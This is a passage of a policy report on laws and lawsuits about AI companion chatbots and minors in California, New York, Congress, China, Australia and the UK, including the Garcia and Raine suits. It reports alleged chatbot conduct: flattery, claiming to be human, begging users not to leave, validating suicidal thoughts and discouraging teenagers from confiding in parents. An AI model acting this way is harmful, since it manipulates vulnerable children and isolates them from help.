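| 1 July 2027 | Default settings, output rules, crisis duties, risk assessments and advertising limits begin |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first test of safety features with families, and for a public complaints system at the attorney general's office |
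| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits at companies above the revenue threshold |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller companies ends |

As enacted, SB 1119 leaves a gap in California's protections for minors in the first half of 2027. It deletes the break reminders, the unconditional AI disclosure and the measures against sexual content that SB 243 requires for known minors, but their replacements do not take effect until July. The suicide protocol for all users remains in force. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, which the legislature could correct with a short bill.

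### Toys with chatbots

Until 1 January 2031, California's SB 867 prohibits anyone from making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) gives the final definition of a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The law does not stop families from keeping toys they already own. LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) records final votes of 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly. Newsom signed the bill on the same day as SB 1119.

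Senator Steve Padilla's office presents the toy ban as a four-year pause to let lawmakers write safety standards before a new class of product reaches children. There is little evidence on how talking toys affect young children, so the ban is a precaution, though it is easier to justify than a ban on chatbots for teenagers.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected to an earlier version that covered products for anyone under 18. It warned that the ban would include tutoring tools with playful designs, and that lawmakers will face the same safety questions when the ban expires. The enacted bill partly addresses the first objection by lowering the age to 16 and covering only physical products. The second objection is correct. The law commissions no research and sets no deadline for a safety standard, so lawmakers could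 know little more in 2031 than they do now.

SB 867's ban does not cover every talking toy. The bill uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as SB 243, so a toy that answers questions about dinosaurs and remembers nothing from one day to the next might be exempt. Gabbo, the plush toy that holds spoken conversations, would be harder to exempt if it can get to know a child over time. A manufacturer might remove a toy's memory to keep selling it, which would at least make it less manipulative.

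### New York's twelve unsafe features

A 2025 New York law requires AI companions to have safeguards on suicide and self-harm. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) leaves that law in place and covers far more products. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not the system can meet a user's social needs. This definition plainly covers ChatGPT, and as worded it also covers most AI tutors, talking toys and game characters that run on a language model.

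The law exempts systems that a company provides solely for customer service, or solely for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems for a business's internal use. A homework tutor could perhaps qualify as research assistance, but only if it refused to discuss anything else, such as a bad day at school.

A provider may not offer an unsafe feature unless it has checked the user's age by a permitted method and the user is not a known minor. In practice, adults whose age has not been checked also get the restricted version. The law lists twelve unsafe features. It calls them all design features but defines most by what the chatbot writes, so they are grouped below by what they cover.

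| Clause | Unsafe feature |
|---|---|
| **Output rules** | |
| (a) | Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional person or character that is human, alive or feels human emotions |
| (b) | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure |
| (c) | Presenting replies as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals |
| (d) | Flattery or sycophancy |
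| (e) | Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response |
| (g) | Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature |
| (i) | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse |
| (j) | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professionals and suitable adults |
| (l) | Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |
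| **Design rules** | |
| (f) | Using health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session |
| (h) | Any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, once the attorney general has identified it in regulations |
| (k) | Optimising for engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails |

Clauses (a) to (c) would prohibit almost everything that companion apps now offer minors. A provider could not offer a New York teenager a character presented as a human friend, a fictional being with feelings or a romantic partner. It could still offer a chatbot that answers in plain language and doesn't claim to know or like the user. Judging by Kim and colleagues' experiment, most children would probably find it about as helpful. California restricts many of the same claims but seems more permissive about openly artificial characters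 that make no emotional or romantic claims.

Clause (a) also creates problems outside friendship. It prohibits a chatbot from suggesting that it is a human character, so a chatbot could not play Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson, even if no pupil were deceived. Under clause (b), a language tutor could not call itself the child's teacher. Under clause (c), a chatbot could tell a 15-year-old that the second of her two poems has the stronger ending, but not that it prefers the second. These restrictions do children little good. The attorney general could decline to pursue the silliest cases, but a company's lawyers will advise it on what the statute prohibits, not on which cases a prosecutor is likely to bring.

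The memory rule in clause (f) is more worrying. The 14-year-old in the earlier example confides suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks for help with a goodbye letter on Tuesday. The proposed EU KIDS Act and SB 1119 both let the chatbot use Monday's disclosure to keep her safe. The New York text has no such exception and forbids the chatbot to use information about a minor's mental health from any earlier session, so the chatbot may have to treat her request as one for an ordinary letter. The same rule would prevent it from remembering a boy's nut allergy. The legislature should add a safety exception before a case like this occurs.

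New York's legislators may have an opportunity to do so, since they often amend a new law early in the following year as part of an agreement with the governor. The attorney general can also write regulations to carry out the law, though a regulation that contradicted clause (f) would be open to challenge.

### How New York enforces its list

Only the attorney general can sue under S9051B, for up to $25,000 per violation. She can also ask a court to make a company return its profits, pay damages, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An order to destroy an algorithm could be worse than a fine for a company whose main asset is a model. Terms of use that waive a user's protection are void, and a court can hold affiliated companies liable together if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid responsibility.

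The law does not define what counts as one violation. A company whose chatbot sent one child 1,000 unlawful flattering messages could owe $25 million if each message is a violation, but at most $25,000 if violations are counted per user.

New York also has no equivalent of California's "reasonable measures" standard. A feature is unsafe if it generates a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction, so a provider with excellent safeguards could still be liable for a single prohibited reply. Many people would accept such strict liability for encouragement of suicide, but applying it to flattery raises the same problem that defeated AB 1064.

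| | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Nearly all generative chatbots, with narrow exemptions |
| Duty regarding replies | Reasonable measures to prevent them | Outright prohibition |
| Memory | Off by default, with exceptions for safety and preferences | No personal or health information from earlier sessions |
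| Notifications and time limits | Yes, by default | No specific rule |
| Parents' role | Can change the defaults | Cannot consent to an unsafe feature |
| Independent audit | Yes, from 2029 for the largest companies | No |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm | Attorney general |

The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), from a New York employers' group, opposed an earlier version in May. It called the definitions overbroad and predicted that they would effectively ban minors from educational and general-purpose tools. The criticism of breadth still applies to the final definition, but "effectively ban" overstates the effect, because a provider can keep teenage users by offering them a plainer chatbot. A smaller provider may still find this too risky at $25,000 per violation and exclude teenagers.

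The sponsors thought waiting was the greater risk. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with Attorney General Letitia James and the nonprofit Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Its sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, argued that lawmakers must regulate chatbot developers to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports. This argument is strong for the clauses on self-harm, secrecy and isolation but much weaker for the ban on personal opinions. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

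### Four approaches in Congress

A company that operates nationwide has to comply with both the California and New York laws and a growing number of others. A federal law could set one standard, but the main bills in Congress take quite different approaches, and none had become law by the start of December 2026.

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. The bill as they introduced it would also make chatbot providers verify users' ages and would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The sponsors argue that technology companies have exposed children to manipulative products for profit and have shown that they will not stop voluntarily.

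The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which also opposes the EU KIDS Act, objects that adults would have to prove their age too, and that a broad definition of a companion could cut teenagers off from ordinary chatbots. A ban that used SB 243's definition, which is based on capabilities, would cover ChatGPT. A definition based on what a provider designs and markets would not, but then a company could sell the same affectionate character as an "assistant". This old problem of definition is much more serious under a ban, because minors lose the whole product instead of a few features.

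The CHATBOT Act relies on parental control. This is closest to what ITIF, a technology policy think tank, recommends. ITIF argues that families differ and that parents can judge their own child better than Congress can. A parent may well know that her 16-year-old uses a chatbot sensibly and her 12-year-old does not. But parental control works badly for children whose parents don't know they use a chatbot, and in Pew's survey more teenagers used chatbots than had parents who thought they did. It also leaves the product unchanged for children whose parents never open the settings. California's approach avoids that weakness because protections are on by default and parents can relax them.

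Like SB 1119, the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) places duties on providers. This approach helps children because it doesn't depend on their parents, and it helps teenagers because they can keep using the product. But it also takes the most work to enforce, because someone has to examine how each chatbot behaves.

The House KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the EU proposal, is a wider package on children's online safety that includes chatbot provisions. In the House draft, these mainly involve telling minors that they are talking to an AI, giving them crisis resources and suggesting breaks. They offer roughly the same protection as California's SB 243, which the state decided within a year was not enough.

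### Would a federal law replace the state laws?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption. The effect of a federal chatbot law on California's and New York's laws therefore depends less on how it regulates chatbots than on its preemption clause.

States can keep stricter rules if Congress sets a minimum standard, but not if it sets a maximum. Between these, the effect on state law depends largely on the wording of the federal clause. A clause that displaces only state laws "in conflict with" a federal duty to disclose would leave SB 1119's limits on memory in place, because a provider can obey both. A clause that displaces any state law "relating to" chatbots and minors would probably override all of SB 1119 and S9051B.

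The House KIDS Act's drafters intended it to displace state laws on the matters it covers, but those matters can be read narrowly or widely. On a narrow reading, they are disclosure, crisis resources and breaks, and California could keep its rules on romantic role-play and advertising. On a wide reading, they are the safety of minors on chatbots generally. Children in California and New York would then lose protection, while children in states without a law would gain some. Most states had not passed a chatbot law by July, so the bill might help more children than it harmed in the short term. But it would also stop states from trying stricter rules when nobody yet knows which rules work.

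The GUARD Act would make much of the state legislation redundant even if it preempted none of it, because companies could no longer offer companions to minors. Time limits and memory settings would then matter only for general chatbots outside the ban. The parental controls in the CHATBOT Act and the provider duties in the SAFE KIDS Act could operate alongside state rules without much difficulty, unless Congress chose to preempt those rules.

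SB 1119 does not require a provider to do anything that violates federal law, and if a court strikes down one provision, the rest survives. New York's law has a similar clause that preserves the rest if part of it is struck down. Both may need this protection because companies could also challenge the output rules as restrictions on free speech.

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous AI laws". Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026) reports that more than $800 million was at stake for Virginia, where several AI bills then stalled, including one on chatbots and minors. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one told officials drafting a federal framework not to propose overriding state child-safety protections, but that exemption does not clearly cover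 the broadband money. California and New York legislated anyway, but a smaller state that needs the money to connect rural homes may be less willing to risk losing it.

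## What have China, Australia and the United Kingdom done?

China regulates chatbots that simulate a relationship. Australia has so far mainly regulated harmful content, while in the United Kingdom a provider's duties depend on the type of service it runs. If an app offered a 15-year-old a virtual boyfriend who never wrote anything sexual or violent, the provider would break the law in China but probably comply with Australia's current codes, and the British regulator might have no power over the app. Australia's rules are about to change, because its parliament passed a wider law on online harm on 25 November 2026.

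### China: the relationship

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for consultation on 27 December 2025. The CAC and four other government departments issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), on 10 April. The Measures took effect on 15 July.

The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. An AI homework tutor that a child confides in every night could therefore still be covered. The Measures do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion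 and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says they are unlikely to apply to offshore companies.

Two articles deal directly with dependence. Article 10 forbids providers to give a service the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. Article 8 forbids them to pander to users so much that users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships are damaged. A breach of either would be hard to prove, for much the same reasons as under Article 5 of the EU AI Act.

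Article 19 is much easier to apply. When a user asks to leave, by clicking a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly, and the provider may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This covers the manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, including the hint that the companion has one more thing to say, better than any law discussed so far. It also protects adults. A provider might argue that "I should probably go to bed" is small talk and not a request to leave, but that argument would be hard to make about "goodbye".

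Under Article 18, all users must receive a reminder to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, although Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* describe it as a measure for people who show signs of overuse. Users who show such signs probably already know that the replies come from an AI, but they must also see a prominent notice saying so.

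The CAC changed several of the main duties between the draft and the final text.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, in force since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with a list of exclusions |
| Virtual partners and relatives | No ban for minors, but a ban on simulating the relatives of older users | Banned for all minors, with no specific ban for older users |
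| Guardian's consent | Required before any minor uses emotional companionship | Required for other human-like services if the child is under 14 |
| User states an intention to attempt suicide | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for instance by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Two-hour reminder | Pause your use | Watch your time |
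| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The final text is stricter than the draft about what minors may use, but it gives teenagers more freedom within those limits. A 15-year-old can talk to an AI companion without a parent's permission, as long as it does not play the role of a boyfriend or a dead grandmother. This fits the UN Convention's principle of evolving capacities better than the draft did.

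Dropping the requirement for a human to take over is harder to judge. Doubao, ByteDance's general chatbot, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, so staffing it around the clock would have been a huge task. But a suicidal child may now receive only automated help until an adult responds. Unlike California's, the duty to contact someone has no exception for danger at home. The provider may alert an emergency contact instead of a guardian. If a girl's father hits her, that option helps only if she has registered another adult.

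Providers must also offer a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders that the character isn't real. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block characters and limit spending. If a provider identifies a user as a minor, it must switch the service to this mode or take other prescribed measures, and give the user a way to appeal. In this mode, ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang offers only four characters, all for schoolwork, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). However, Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" verify age. Children can also register with an adult's phone number or identity document.

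### How Chinese companies responded

ByteDance and Alibaba shut down the custom characters on their general chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, on the day the Measures took effect. Tencent had removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao two weeks earlier. The Measures did not require the companies to remove these characters for adults. Some users had talked to the same character daily for two years, and others had modelled one on a dead relative. Just Security describes their grief and anger, and the relief of some parents. ByteDance gave Doubao users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, and several smaller apps reported an influx of new users, according to Sixth Tone.

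The main criticism of the Measures is that they are vague. Just Security argues that the uncertain meaning of "sustained emotional interaction" leaves providers to decide what is covered, and that the rules can push them into blunt decisions. It also points out that the safety assessment providers must file has no separate category for emotional dependence. Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, similarly say that the definitions need improvement and that the criteria for vulnerable groups are too simple. They would also consider a user's mental state.

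Officially, the rules are meant to guide the industry, not suppress it. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that the CAC's stated aims include the "healthy development" of these services. Article 3 provides for "tolerant and prudent" supervision, and Article 6 encourages companionship for older people and services that care for children. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had asked whether the draft would cover only companions or virtually all chatbots. The added exclusions partly settle this, but providers still cannot tell from these provisions when a friendly assistant becomes a companion. The case for the ban on virtual partners is clearer. A state-media commentary argued that companies were profiting from children's wish for attention, and that existing minors' modes were often a formality.

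Article 8 also bans content that contradicts "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its history. These bans restrict what a child can learn from a chatbot but don't address dependence on it, so another country could copy the rule on goodbyes without copying these bans.

The fines are very low. The highest, about US$30,000, applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. Regulators can put more pressure on providers by suspending a service. Providers must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for the assessment before listing an app.

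### Australia: the content

Australia's current rules on companions are mostly in codes that industry associations drafted and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered. Registration makes a code enforceable. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, criticised earlier drafts for leaving safety largely to parents and doing too little about companions that simulate sexual interactions with children (eSafety). She registered six revised codes in September 2025, and the last of them took effect on 9 March 2026.

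The codes apply to companions that can generate sexually explicit material, high-impact violence or self-harm material. A provider that does not prevent its chatbot from generating this material must confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to it, at login or when the user asks for it, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. The age checks must be "accurate, robust, fair and reliable" and comply with privacy law. Companions must also provide suitable crisis and mental health information (Medianet, 2026). Separate codes and standards require companies to act against illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images.

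This approach spares adults an age check for ordinary conversation, but it does not address children's emotional attachment to chatbots. A provider that filters out sexual, violent and self-harm content can offer a 10-year-old a character designed to say every night that it misses her, and the codes do not require the provider to find out her age.

A company that disobeys a formal direction to comply with a code risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, questions the Commissioner's rapid expansion into content that is "lawful but awful". Inman Grant answers that society already keeps children out of bars and casinos, and that adults keep full access to legal material. The comparison works well for pornography but less well for self-harm, because a teenager who wants to talk about hurting herself needs a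 careful reply more than an age barrier. The duty to provide crisis information partly deals with this.

On 16 October 2025 the Commissioner also sent legal notices requiring the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protect children. A company that failed to answer could face a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day (eSafety). According to interim findings published on 23 March 2026, Nomi and Chub AI reported having no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators (eSafety). Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies* (2026) reports that Character.AI had introduced or planned age assurance, restrictions on open-ended chat and software that analyses users' moods. Chai reported that it was restricting free access to its companions and redirecting some harmful prompts, or planned to (Digital Policy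 Alert). The notices may have hastened some of these changes, but the regulator announced no fines with the findings.

### Australia's new duty of care

The Digital Duty of Care Act would partly fill the gap around attachment. The government's September 2026 draft required online services to protect users from serious harm. In October it accepted an amendment from the independent MP Kate Chaney that added chatbots to the list of harms. The amendment covers material or conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy" and fosters a child's dependence "in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "huge wake up call" for parliament.

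The amendment does not stop children from using chatbots, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes. It forbids simulated intimacy only when the chatbot also fosters dependence. This makes it narrower than China's ban on virtual partners and similar to the rule in the proposed EU KIDS Act.

Australia's Senate passed the bill after the government agreed with the Greens to let users sue companies directly. *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (Information Age, 2026) reports fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue. Providers must assess their risks in writing every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The new duties will replace the industry codes. The first powers in force cover other matters, such as apps that create fake nude images (Telecompaper),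 so the law may not affect companion providers much yet.

The opposition voted against the law mainly on free speech grounds. Senator Sarah Henderson called its concepts of harm "undefined", and the Liberal Party of Australia (2026) objected that the draft gave the communications minister too much power over lawful speech. According to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*, the regulator rejected the free speech warning and argued that internet companies depend on engagement for their income. That dependence is a good reason to distrust the companies' objections, but it doesn't answer Henderson's complaint. The chatbot amendment is more specific than a general reference to harm, but its boundary is as uncertain as the EU proposal's.

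### The United Kingdom: the type of service

The Online Safety Act 2023 was written mainly for social media and search engines. It covers any service, including a chatbot, that lets users share content with each other, searches more than one website or database, or publishes pornographic images, video or audio. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

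The Act can therefore treat companion apps very differently. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* explains that the Act applies if users can publish characters for others to talk to, as on Character.AI, because the characters' replies count as user-generated content. An app with a single private companion may have no duties under the Act, even if a child becomes far more attached to it. Sexual role-play in text would not bring such an app within the Act either, because the rule on pornography covers only images, video and audio.

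The division can even apply within a single product. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists ChatGPT Search as a search service but makes no finding that the extra duties cover ChatGPT's other replies. If a 13-year-old asks ChatGPT how to lose weight quickly, the answer may be regulated only when ChatGPT searches the web, and she would probably not notice whether it had.

In February 2026 the UK government announced that it would extend the law to chatbots outside the Act, but only to protect users from illegal content. On 18 March the House of Lords went further and voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, while the government preferred regulation, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

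Two laws followed at the end of April, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains the powers they give ministers:

- The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services in order to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit serious offences. Penalties under the Online Safety Act can reach 10% of global revenue.
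- The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets ministers require services to keep out children under a chosen age or restrict particular features for them. Time limits and curfews are among the options. Ministers can also change the age, now 13, at which children can consent to the use of their data.

Both laws mostly create powers, so a companion provider's duties depend on the regulations ministers make. The government's consultation on children's online lives closed on 26 May. Ministers had to report on progress by 29 July and must make regulations within 12 months of that report, so some rules may not exist until summer 2027. DLA Piper (2026) expects restrictions may cover design features as well as access.

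Stephenson Harwood warns that the first power does not cover content that is dangerous but legal, and gives encouragement of suicide and self-harm as an example. That example is debatable, because intentionally encouraging suicide is a crime in England and Wales, though it is less clear how an offence based on intention applies to a chatbot. Emotional dependence is a clearer gap, since it is not illegal for a character to beg a child to stay. Ministers might use the second power to switch off a companion's notifications or bar under-16s from companion apps, but a power over access and features is poorly suited to regulating what a character says when a child tries to leave.

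Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objects that chatbots would need tailored rules, which would make an already over-prescriptive law more complex. Prime Minister Keir Starmer defended the plan by arguing that legislation struggles to keep up with technology (DW). Powers to make regulations allow faster changes but give parliament less chance to amend the details. Fava's concern is reasonable, but the existing law is already complicated if the same question to ChatGPT can produce a regulated or an unregulated answer.

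### The same app in three countries

The practical differences are easiest to see for a private, text-based companion app.

| | China | Australia, current codes | Australia, new Act with Chaney's amendment | United Kingdom, before new regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Continuing emotional interaction with a human-like character | Ability to generate sexual, violent or self-harm material | Serious harm, including fostering a child's dependence | Being a user-to-user, search or pornography service |
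| Non-sexual virtual boyfriend for a 15-year-old | Banned | Allowed | A breach if he fosters dependence in place of human relationships | No specific rule |
| Character begs a child to stay after she asks to leave | Banned | Not covered | Possibly a breach, on the same condition | Not covered |
| Sexually explicit text | Banned | Only for users confirmed as adults | Minors must be protected | Usually not covered |

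Australia's content rule is the easiest of the three to enforce, but it misses most of what makes companions different from other software. The British test can impose demanding duties on a harmless chatbot because it has a search function, yet impose none on an app built around affection. China's test comes closest to addressing the reason for regulating companions, though the shutdowns suggest that companies will remove popular features when they can't tell where the boundary is.

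Australia may soon have to decide when an AI companion has taken the "place of human relationships". A provider could argue that its companion has not done so, since many teenagers also take their concerns to friends or family. If the courts accepted that argument whenever a child still had someone to talk to, the amendment would protect only the most isolated children, and only after they had become isolated.

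## Which companies have faced legal action, and on what grounds?

Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Luka, the company behind Replika, have faced legal action over chatbots that children used. Families, US states and an Italian regulator brought these cases under product liability, consumer protection and privacy law, without needing a statute specific to chatbots. The cases have led to settlements, a €5 million fine and some substantial changes to products, but no American jury has yet decided whether a chatbot caused a child's death.

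### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court that October. She alleged that he had fallen in love with a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that his mental health declined sharply soon after he began using the app.

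Most of her allegations concerned the app's design. She alleged that characters insisted they were real people, that some posed as therapists, and that the company did not check users' ages or give them a proper way to report problems. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Garcia (2025) also criticised chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. On 21 May 2025 she allowed most of it to continue, including the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The ruling therefore did not establish that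 the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death.

The most important part of the ruling concerns product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. On this view, a family can sue over missing age checks but not merely because a character wrote something cruel.

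The law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that design choices are part of a company's expression, and that nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it writes. He has a point about a character that claims to be human, because that defect consists of words. His argument is weaker for age checks or notifications, which a company can change without changing what the chatbot writes in a conversation.

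Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as the maker of a component. Goldman fears that any company supplying a language model could become liable for every app built on it, and might stop supplying outside developers. But Garcia alleged that Google built the underlying model and took a substantial part in integrating it into the app. A supplier that only rents out a model could try to argue that its case is different.

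The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had reviewed the ruling. The agreement covers Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The ruling is therefore a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other courts can follow or ignore.

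### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named SB 1119, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Adam had died by suicide that April. According to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

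The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) lists seven claims. Four concern defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action, which covers the claims Adam could have brought had he lived. The parents also allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Proving this would help them show that a safer design was feasible.

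In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, because a chatbot can keep recommending a helpline and still make a child less likely to tell his parents. A jury would need to see the full conversations to judge which influence was stronger.

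No jury will decide the Raines' case against OpenAI soon. On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped it with 11 others against the company so that a single judge could manage them, and paused all 12 until that judge was appointed. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Some of the plaintiffs are adults or the families of adults, so the proceedings are not only about children.

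The lawyers who asked for the cases to be grouped blamed many of the techniques that researchers associate with dependence: persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to continue the conversation and constant availability. The families must now prove that these features harmed particular people, and the research on lasting dependence will give them only limited help.

In July 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the existing group of about two dozen cases could grow to 50 or more and that the litigation might last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, including one brought by a Lebanese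 father whose 15-year-old son had died by suicide (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not.

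The states allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to flatter users and imitate human emotion to hold their attention and make them dependent. Arizona adds that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without getting proper consent or doing enough to identify which users are children. A mother and her two children had filed a proposed class action over children's data the day before.

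A consumer protection claim has an advantage over a wrongful death claim because a state can usually win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death. But courts often treat general boasts about safety as too vague to mislead anyone, so the states will need specific statements. The states cite the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. These are more promising because parents use such ratings to decide what a child may install.

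The states also allege a public nuisance, a claim that traditionally covers dangers to a whole community's health. They want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that they also object to OpenAI's autonomous agents and want to restrict its development of self-improving models. These last demands have little to do with children and could make a settlement harder to reach.

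OpenAI answered that it has built stronger protections for young users than many competitors and that "no system can be perfect". It said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. The average is weak evidence about dependence, because a small group could spend hours a day on ChatGPT without raising it much.

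OpenAI had already faced government suits. Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT contributes to addiction among young users (ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI claiming its downplaying safety issues*, 2026). British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2025, 44 attorneys general had warned companies that romantic role-play or therapeutic dialogue with minors might break consumer protection law, according to CHILD USA, a child protection think tank. That warning makes it harder for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen such a claim.

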